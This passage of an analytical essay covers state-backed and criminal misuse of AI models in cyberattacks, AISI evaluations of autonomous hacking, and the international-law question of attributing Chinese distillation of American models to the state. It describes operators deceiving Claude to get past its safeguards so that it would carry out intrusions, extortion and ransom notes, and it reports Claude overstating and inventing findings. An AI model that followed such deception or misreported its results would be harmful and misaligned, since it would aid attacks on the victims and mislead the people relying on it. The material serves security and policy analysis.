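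### The developer's own government

RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret. It warns that protecting them will be significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power in domestic operations. Such a service can enter the building, detain an engineer or pressure the electricity supplier without crossing a border or fearing arrest. RAND's list of attacks includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, but a company's guards could not stop an army at any security level. A government that can lawfully order a developer to hand over its weights also doesn't need to steal them.

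The usual remedies for foreign theft involve the developer's own government more closely in its security. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of raising American developers' security, from self-regulation to legally binding standards. It assesses only the binding standards, which include inspections and government penetration tests, as defending against nation-state threats. These standards also place the heaviest burden on industry. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society for their priorities. The most important was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. That interest bears more on the recommendations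 about testing and audits than on deterrence, which only a government could carry out.

There is a good practical case for government help. A private employer cannot investigate an applicant as thoroughly as a security service can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be enough for SL5. They mention classified contracts, shared intelligence and new legal powers as possible ways to involve the government. Each would make it harder for a foreign agency to place someone inside the company. Each would also tell officials more about how the company guards its weights, and state vetting would give officials a say in who may work near the weights. A developer worried only about foreign spies can consider this acceptable, but one that also worries about its own government has to decide how much help it can safely accept.

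## State-backed and criminal hackers using the same AI models

Hackers can use an AI developer's model without stealing its weights, by opening an account or stealing someone else's. Spies and criminals therefore sometimes use the same service at the same time, and the developer can compare what they do with it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published several such cases. Two of them, from the summer and autumn of 2025, are close enough in date and method to compare.

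### An espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. It spent ten days mapping the operation and closing accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

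Human operators chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the first attack on a target, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

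The percentage measures only labour that Anthropic could see. The operators had to build the software that fed tasks to Claude and choose which thirty organisations to target. Anthropic also found signs that they handed their access to other teams once the first job was done. Those teams may have used a different AI model or none. If they were large, Claude's share of the whole campaign was much smaller than 80 per cent.

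Claude also overstated its findings often and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Invented intelligence could do more damage than an invented password that wastes an hour, because the spies might pass the intelligence on to their own government.

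The group relied overwhelmingly on free software that professional security testers use, and most of its own programming went into connecting those tools to Claude. Anthropic compared the operation's scale to that of nation-state campaigns, but nothing else about it obviously required a state. By RAND's grades, the staff time and software Anthropic described would put the campaign far below OC5.

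### The evidence for a Chinese state sponsor

The trade site SecureWorld (2025) reported that Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attribution, but Anthropic did not publish its reasons. It called the group well resourced and professionally coordinated, and the targets were the kind that interest intelligence agencies. Both descriptions would also fit a private contractor or a gang that sells secrets. Anthropic also did not say what it meant by "state-sponsored", which on Healey's spectrum could mean anything from a government that encourages private hackers to one that uses its own officers.

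Critics complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone else to check its account. Security firms usually release technical indicators with such a report, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Anthropic released none for GTG-1002. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the company had made bold, speculative claims without verifiable evidence.

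The complaint is fair, but it weakens some of Anthropic's claims more than others. The company had records of what the operators asked and what Claude did, so it was well placed to describe the work. It is harder to establish who the operators were, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for that. Anthropic also had an interest in the story because it made Claude look impressive, but the story embarrassed the company too, since its safeguards had failed for long enough to let the campaign begin.

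### An extortionist with the same tool

A few weeks before it detected GTG-1002, Anthropic (2025) reported on a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and demand money for it. According to The Japan Times (2025), the scheme affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. It is unclear from these accounts how many victims paid.

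The extortionist used Claude for both the break-ins and the blackmail. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude analyzed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and it wrote the ransom notes. GTG-1002 and the extortionist used the model for much the same technical work until they had stolen the data. GTG-1002 then had Claude rank the data by intelligence value, while the extortionist had it estimate how much the victim could pay.

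OODA Loop, a security news site, quoted Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that one person could now do what might once have taken a team of sophisticated attackers, and that Claude had carried out the operation "end-to-end". In November, however, Anthropic contrasted GTG-1002 with the operations it had reported that summer, in which people had still been very much in control. Both statements can be true, because a model may help at every stage of a crime while a person directs each one. But the contrast counts against the simplest version of the argument, that the lone criminal had already caught up with state-backed hackers, because the state-backed group had a better system for running the same model without supervision.

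### What developers reported in 2026

Google's threat analysts published a more cautious account in February 2026, based mainly on misuse of the company's Gemini models in late 2025. Hackers working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used Gemini to research targets, write deceptive messages and help with code. One North Korean group, whose members posed as recruiters, used it to profile people at defence and security companies. Criminals used Gemini too, sometimes without knowing it. An underground service sold as a purpose-built hacking model actually ran on commercial models, including Gemini. Google had not seen any of these groups gain a capability that fundamentally changed the threat.

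Seven months later, Anthropic drew a much stronger conclusion in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of them are especially useful here because the people behind them differed so much.

| Who used Claude | Purpose | Scale, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A group whose methods and targets matched Russian state espionage | Intelligence on Ukraine, European governments and drone makers | More than 20 organisations targeted; hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data |
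| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Extortion and the sale of data | More than a terabyte taken from one technology provider; in another case, login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Espionage and a search for unknown software flaws | About 50 organisations targeted; more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month |
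| One French-speaking activist | Exposing people linked to a political movement | 42 targets, with internal access to at least 14 |

Anthropic concluded that AI had given non-state attackers capabilities that only states used to have, and that the two now differed mainly in what they wanted. It told investigators to stop treating sophistication as a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking, Anthropic found patterns that contradict the assumption that technical skill shows how dangerous an attacker is. Scale alone no longer identifies the attacker either. Single operators in the September report handled dozens of victims at once, and by OpenAI's own account, AI agents being tested attacked a real company in July 2026 with no state or criminal behind them.

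The activist got into a third of his targets, while the state-backed group GTG-1002 got into a handful of its thirty. Most of that difference probably comes from the targets, since political parties and small media outlets tend to have weaker security than government agencies and large technology companies. Claude had also improved in the meantime. The activist's campaign still shows that one person could target dozens of organisations, which is more than most lone hackers could have attempted before.

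The students are harder to classify. Their automated systems gathered military and government material that an intelligence service would want, and one of them, a former intern at a Chinese security company, was interviewing for an offensive security job at another. Anthropic called their work espionage but did not say that any government had ordered it. When they broke into networks by hand, their victims were all in China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence service. They may have been contractors or ambitious students building a portfolio. A government could later hire such people and acquire everything they had found.

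Anthropic described these as its most striking cases, not typical ones. They also leave out anyone the company failed to catch. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic was again making claims nobody could verify. The complaint applies less to this report than to the one on GTG-1002, because this one includes technical indicators for several operations and links the Russian group to earlier public research. Outsiders still cannot check how much the attackers would have managed without Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, and that none of the attacks relied on an entirely new technique.

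### A state that steals for a living

North Korea has a seat at the United Nations, embassies, a large army and nuclear weapons, but its hackers steal from people. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. Five days later, the FBI announced that North Korea was responsible. It called the activity TraderTraitor and published addresses the money had gone to, so that other exchanges could refuse to handle it.

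The FBI's notice did not explain how the bureau had connected the thieves to the North Korean government, so readers had to trust its attribution, as they did Anthropic's. But cryptocurrency moves on public ledgers, and private investigators had independently traced the coins and linked them to earlier thefts that they also blamed on North Korea. There is no public record of what customers type into Claude, so outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attribution in the same way.

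North Korea is probably legally responsible for the Bybit theft, because American officials place the hackers in its military intelligence service and a state answers for what its own organs do, whatever the motive. Judged by their conduct alone, the thieves would count as organised criminals, since the United Nations definition depends on a group's purpose and theirs was money. Investigators who relied on the usual assumption that states steal secrets and gangs steal money would have suspected the wrong culprit.

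North Korea also has thousands of its citizens working remotely for foreign technology firms under stolen or invented identities. Many of them live in China and Russia, and most of their pay goes to the government. In June 2025 American prosecutors described schemes that had placed such workers in more than a hundred American companies. One was a Californian defence contractor that developed AI-powered equipment, and the prosecutors alleged that someone abroad had used the worker's access to copy export-controlled files.

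AI has made this deception easier. Alongside the extortion case, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean employment scheme in which workers used Claude to get jobs and then to do them. According to Anthropic, some could not otherwise have written basic code or held a professional conversation in English. The North Korean government previously needed years to train people for this work.

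For an AI company, such an employee is both a fraud and a possible spy. RAND lists placing an agent on the staff as one way to get a model's weights, and even if a worker applied only for the salary, his superiors may want the weights once he has access. Until he copies something, he behaves like any other remote worker, so the employer can't tell from his conduct whether he is there to spy or only to earn money.

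### What stolen money can buy

The $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit is about nineteen times the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, but staying at the frontier now costs far more. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The stolen money would cover less than five days of spending at that rate.

A thief also can't spend the money as freely as a company can. Launderers take a share, exchanges freeze some of the coins, and the rest has to pass through people willing to break sanctions. The most advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers, and American export controls forbid their sale to North Korea. Smugglers can get some, but a training run on the scale of a leading laboratory's needs tens of thousands in one place, as much electricity as a power station produces, and engineers who have done it before.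 Few of those engineers would move to North Korea, and a project of that size would be hard to hide in another country.

The same money goes much further if someone else has already trained the model. A server with eight high-end AI chips costs perhaps $300,000 to $400,000, and a few of them can run many large models. Even the extortionist's maximum takings of $8.5 million would have bought about twenty servers. A thief can also use stolen money to buy software flaws from a broker, bribe an employee, or pay for accounts under false names. A rich thief therefore gets more from stealing or misusing a model than from building one, and the cases that developers have reported fit this pattern.

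Some criminals steal their access to AI models. The ShinyHunters affiliates took their victims' AI keys during break-ins and charged further attacks to the victims' accounts. The activist ran his whole campaign on stolen keys for a month. Another Russian-speaking criminal, whom Anthropic labelled GTG-50020, had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology platforms, and in one case tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. He then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to use a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, rather than to copy its weights. He tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed. The attempt is still notable because people usually associate attacks on unreleased models with intelligence agencies.

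### How well models attack on their own

CyberScoop headlined its article on the September report *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, and many readers drew the same conclusion. Whether it is true depends partly on what the models can do without expert guidance. The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before and after release.

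AISI tests how well AI models can attack simulated company networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about twenty machines, starting from a foothold inside the network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the first complete attack by any model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

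Models with public weights matter more for criminals, since nobody can ban a user who runs the model on his own machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with its American counterpart, CAISI, tested a third just before its developer was due to publish the weights.

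| Model | Weights | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | No complete attack; 16 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Closed | 3 of 10 attempts complete; 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | 6 of 10 attempts complete |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 3 of 10 attempts complete |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | No complete attack; 11 steps on average |
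| Kimi K3 | Open | 1 of 10 attempts complete; 17 steps on average |

AISI found that the two open models it tested performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI used a different measure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and estimated that the later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Kimi K3 fits the same pattern, since its average of 17 steps in July roughly equals what Opus 4.6, a model from February, had managed.

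A lag of a few months is short compared with the time a hospital or town council takes to replace its computers. The lag may differ between skills. UK AISI and CAISI also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. AISI also warned that its figures from earlier models do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

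AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated research company with much stronger security than the earlier networks and no deliberate way in. They succeeded in every run that they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. This weakens the objection that the earlier networks were too easy because AISI had filled them with known weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to an amateur.

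That price covers only the computing. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not have bought the same service for $168. The network had automated protection but nobody monitoring it, some Windows defences were off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it did not show that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

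The tests therefore support part of the claim. A criminal who has a current open model and a foothold in a small, badly defended network may sometimes be able to have the model carry out the rest of the attack. With a closed model and a way around its safeguards, he could probably attempt harder targets. The tests don't yet cover the operations that set intelligence agencies apart, in which an intruder has to stay hidden for years from trained people who are looking for him.

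### What a model does not supply

Much of the argument depends on which costs AI reduces. In the invented example, the spy agency and the criminal group each spent $20 million on tools, but the group paid nearly fifteen times as much per operation because it spread that cost over four operations and the agency spread it over 100. That fixed cost can be split into software, *S*, which a model can help to write, and access, *A*, which it can't, such as a long-standing presence in a telephone network. The average cost of an operation is then (*S* + *A*)/*n* + *m*, with *n* and *m* as before.

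| Invented figures, after AI cuts the cost of software to a twentieth | Spy agency | Criminal group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All $20 million was software | $160,000 | $400,000 | 2.5 |
| Half was software and half was access | $255,000 | $2.775 million | About 11 |

If nearly all of a state's advantage over a criminal gang lies in its software, AI removes most of that advantage. If half lies in access, the gang still pays about eleven times as much as the state. Ordinary break-ins, which make up most of what Anthropic has reported, are closer to the first case. The attacks that RAND's experts thought only OC4 or OC5 operations could manage are probably closer to the second.

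An intelligence service can gain access through officers who spend years winning someone's trust and agents who already work where the secrets are. It may also control a telephone exchange or have a secret arrangement with a supplier. A model can draft a recruiter's first messages, but it can't meet an engineer for dinner or carry a drive out of a building. It can help an impostor pass an interview, as the North Korean workers showed, but even they needed accomplices in the United States to receive company laptops and keep them connected.

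Some hacking now depends less on being physically near the target. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers with a car full of equipment outside the headquarters of the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague. They had come to break into its wireless network. The Russian group in the September 2026 report reached travellers remotely, by breaking into at least three companies that run wireless networks for hotels. It was most interested in guests with some connection to Ukraine. That kind of access used to require somebody in the hotel or the car park, and a criminal with the same skills could now copy the method.

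The four officers in The Hague had diplomatic passports, so the Dutch put them on a plane home the same day, whereas a criminal caught with that equipment would have gone to prison. The two Iranians whom American prosecutors charged over the SamSam attacks in 2018 appear to have avoided arrest by staying at home, but hackers in that position depend on a government's tolerance, which may end. Using an AI model does not give a criminal immunity, and one who attacks dozens of organisations a month gives police in many countries a reason to look for him.

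Neither kind of user controls the supply of the model, either. Anthropic banned the accounts of both the spies and the extortionist, who then had to find access some other way. A state with a strong AI industry can use its own companies' models and order those companies to help, while a criminal has to steal another account, find a careless reseller, or settle for whatever open models others have published.

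## Chinese AI firms copying American models

Three Chinese companies made the open models in the British and American hacking tests. Z.AI (also called Zhipu) makes GLM, Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and DeepSeek sells models under its own name. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the American agency for civilian cyber defence) accused these three and three other Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The agencies added that the Chinese government probably knew. Disputes over one company copying another usually belong in a commercial court. International law has rules for deciding whether a state is also responsible for the copying, based on the part it played.

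### How distillation works

Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". The copier sends the teacher many questions, keeps the answers, and adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to answer the same way. For a question *x* and the teacher's answer *y*, training lowers −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p* is the probability that the student would give that answer. This is zero if the student is certain to give the teacher's answer, and it rises as that answer becomes less likely. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts, and the copier then trains the student to earn higher grades.

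Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. They can also distil a competitor's model if they can query it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes a 2024 university project. Researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

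A distiller gets only what a model's answers reveal, whereas someone who steals the weights gets everything in the model, including skills he never thought to ask about. The distiller also needs a fairly good model to start with and the chips to train it further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation mostly helps with post-training, which refines a model for particular tasks. Pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, still takes an enormous amount of computing power. DeepSeek has said that it pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens of Claude's answers would be less than 0.1 per cent of that.

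At $25 per million, a price Anthropic has charged for the output of its Opus models, those ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, which could still be a bargain. The copying firm avoids much of the expense of working out what good answers look like, and it owns the resulting model, so it can improve the model or publish its weights. The original model's safeguards may not carry over to the copy, which matters most if the firm publishes the copy's weights.

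### What the agencies alleged

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the companies using it secretly, on a huge scale and in violation of the American companies' terms of use. They describe distillation as the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

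That last claim is contested. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 owes its gains to distillation. The advisory's dates also seem inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after DeepSeek released R1. Later revisions of V3 and R1 might explain part of the mismatch, but the advisory doesn't mention any.

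The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They did not write that Beijing ordered, paid for or helped with the campaigns, nor did they call the companies state-sponsored, the term Anthropic had used for the GTG-1002 hackers. American intelligence analysts are supposed to use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent. If the agencies followed that convention, they saw a roughly 20 to 45 per cent chance that the government did not know. Their passage on attribution gives no reasons for the judgement.

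### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In its September report on misuse, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five. The totals cover different periods, so the last column gives daily averages, assuming that "between May and July" means all 92 days of those three months.

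| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, as claimed by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

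The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. The government agencies' list overlaps with Anthropic's, but it includes StepFun and omits Xiaomi and SenseTime.

As with GTG-1002, outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the copier learned. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models', so some of the traffic served paying users as well as training. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported limits on China's access to chips, which gives it a reason to present the copying as a threat to national security. The numbers could still be right, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity.

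### China's reply

China responded to the advisory the next day. According to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was "a common practice" that American companies use too. The ministry accused the United States of wanting to monopolize the AI industry. It also promised countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance. CNA's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* adds that in July China had accused American developers of training on Chinese examples.

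The ministry is right that distillation is common, as the agencies themselves had said, but this doesn't answer the allegation that the companies used false accounts to get at services closed to them. The complaint of double standards is stronger, because American developers trained their models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking. The state-run Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory contained no evidence. It also quoted Liu Wei, an engineering professor in Beijing, who objected that Washington was forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese government.

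### When a company's act becomes the state's

Liu's objection is legal as well as political. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in its *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on many of them as a statement of customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Four of the later articles offer possible grounds for attributing the six companies' conduct to China.

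**State organs (Article 4).** A state is responsible for the conduct of its ministries, army, police, courts and local governments. Its own law normally determines which bodies are its organs, and under Chinese law the six are companies. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, will also treat a group as an organ if it depends completely on the state and is merely its instrument. A company with its own customers, investors and products would hardly meet that test. Full state ownership alone does not make a company an organ, because the commission regards a company as separate from the state that owns it unless there is some further ground.

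**Delegated authority (Article 5).** A state is responsible for what a private body does while doing government work that the state's law empowers it to do. The commission's examples include security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. If Chinese law gave Alibaba the job of policing some part of the internet, China could be responsible for how Alibaba did it. Article 5 would not cover Alibaba training a model for sale, because that is ordinary business and not government work.

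**Instructions, direction or control (Article 8).** A state is responsible for an act that private people carry out on its instructions or under its direction or control. This test applies to the specific act, so in the Contra case the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test, "overall control", for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice refused to adopt it for state responsibility. To attribute the distillation to China on this ground, the United States would need evidence that an official told a company to collect Claude's answers, or ran the collection. The government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general, for example in a policy package on AI in manufacturing that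 eight agencies issued in January 2026, but they do not tell anyone to distil American models.

A useful contrast is the hacking contractor in Nanjing described in *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article. The company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized internet domains that supported the company's scanning and relay tools. A prosecutor in such a case can look for a client, a contract and a list of targets. If a state client chose the targets, the break-ins are probably the state's acts, even though the contractor, like DeepSeek, is a private company.

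**Later adoption (Article 11).** A state can make private conduct its own afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it, but praise alone is not enough. In November 1979 militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, apparently without orders. Iran's leaders then approved the occupation and decided to keep the hostages, and the International Court of Justice held that this made the continuing occupation an act of the Iranian state. China has defended distillation as a technique and denied the accusations about these campaigns, which falls far short of adopting them.

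None of the four articles makes a state responsible for what it merely knows about. Otherwise, a government with extensive surveillance would be responsible for every crime and contract breach it knew of. Healey's spectrum does assign some responsibility to a government that knows and does nothing, but it is not a legal test. Knowledge can support an argument for control if there are other signs of control, such as payments or shared staff, but the advisory reports none.

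Even if the United States proved that the Chinese government had ordered the copying, it would still have to name the obligation that China had broken. A company's terms of use bind its customers, not foreign states, and international law does not clearly forbid peacetime espionage as such. The closest fit is probably Xi Jinping and Barack Obama's September 2015 promise that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" online theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. That was a political promise rather than a treaty, and it is unclear whether answers that a company sells to the public can be its trade secrets.

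### A duty to prevent harm

A state's knowledge matters more under a separate rule about what a state fails to do. In October 1946, two British warships struck mines off the coast of Albania, and more than forty sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states.

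Under this rule, China would be responsible for failing to act against distillation, not for the copying itself. There is also better evidence of Beijing's knowledge than the advisory suggests, at least for recent months. According to Reuters, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard method, said it was open to acting if the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft, and made no specific promises. From then on, Beijing at least knew of the allegation, and it has ample power to investigate companies in China.

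It is harder to show that copying Claude violates a right of the United States, rather than just an American company's contracts. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber law by experts the CCDCOE convened, would also require serious adverse consequences for the other state. Lost sales probably don't qualify, but copying dangerous capabilities without their safeguards might, if someone could show that it had happened. Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace or is only a standard they have agreed to aim for. Washington could make this argument, but it is weak on present evidence.

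### Beijing's hold over its companies

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that help. Article 8 requires the agencies to respect people's lawful rights, but a company would have little chance of defeating a demand in court. American officials who regard Chinese AI companies as extensions of the state usually mean something broader than these legal obligations.

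The Communist Party is also present inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch wherever there are at least three party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate one. The party committee has a formal say in major decisions at state-owned firms, but its influence at private firms varies and is hard to see from outside. Since 2021, state-backed investors have also taken one per cent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, with a board seat in ByteDance's case, and funds belonging to several city governments have invested in Z.AI.

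Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* links the copying to China's military. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, China tries to move technology from companies to its armed forces. Researchers at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, have found dozens of army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. American officials say that DeepSeek has willingly supported military and intelligence operations and will probably continue to. But anyone can download the models, and an army can use them without the developer's help, so the contracts are weaker evidence of willing support than they seem.

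These powers establish what Beijing could make a company do, while the commission's articles concern what it did make a company do on a particular occasion. An American developer deciding whether to sell to a Chinese company has good reason to assume that anything the company learns may reach the Chinese state, because the company could not refuse to share it. But holding China responsible for a past campaign requires evidence of an order, which is unusually hard to get because Article 7 imposes secrecy. Neither the lack of a visible order nor the statute itself shows whether Beijing gave one.

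### Companies with interests of their own

The companies had ordinary business reasons to distil. Distillation saves money and time, and chip restrictions have made computing power scarce in China. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the answer to one expensive query to an American model could be reused repeatedly in training a local one. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, as a business racing to launch a product might be expected to do. Z.AI and MiniMax both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

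The Chinese firms also compete for the same users, and each developer that Anthropic described seems to have collected the models' answers separately. It would have made more sense for a state programme to collect the answers once and share them. The rivalry has limits, since Alibaba has invested in Moonshot and some of the campaigns used the same commercial middlemen, but shared investors and suppliers are common in any industry.

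Some of the best evidence that the Chinese government does not direct the copying comes from the requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded to Claude. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person, including pictures from cameras outside army facilities in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case system for a city police force. A government in charge of the copying would be unlikely to have let its army's and police's data go to an American company, though one part of the government may have known about the forwarding while another did not. The requests also show that soldiers and police use the products, which is what worries American officials.

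The Chinese government has punished technology companies that displeased it. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion in 2021 for abusing its market position, and in 2022 they fined the taxi company Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws, a year after it had listed in New York despite the regulators' misgivings. The government would not have needed to punish these companies if they had simply been instruments of the state, so the cases suggest that Chinese companies act on their own until the government objects. But the punishments worked, and executives at other companies will have noticed. One person told Reuters that AI developers had recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which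 they would not have needed to ask if they already had orders.

### American companies under the same tests

In July 2025 the American defence department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Under the commission's articles, this does not make the companies part of the American state, because a contract does not turn a company into a state organ and selling software is not a governmental power. However, if American officers told a company's staff to run a particular operation against a foreign network, the operation would be an American act under Article 8, regardless of the contract's wording.

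Other signs of state influence have American counterparts too. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about ten per cent in the chipmaker Intel. In June the army had commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including senior managers from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. Under Article 4, these executives are organs of the state only while on duty as officers. American law can also compel companies to help intelligence agencies, but an American company has a far better chance than a Chinese one of resisting in court or complaining in public, and it has no party branch in its offices. These differences are a strong reason to trust the two countries' companies differently, but they don't affect attribution, which depends in both countries on who directed the act.

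### Sanctions and charges since September

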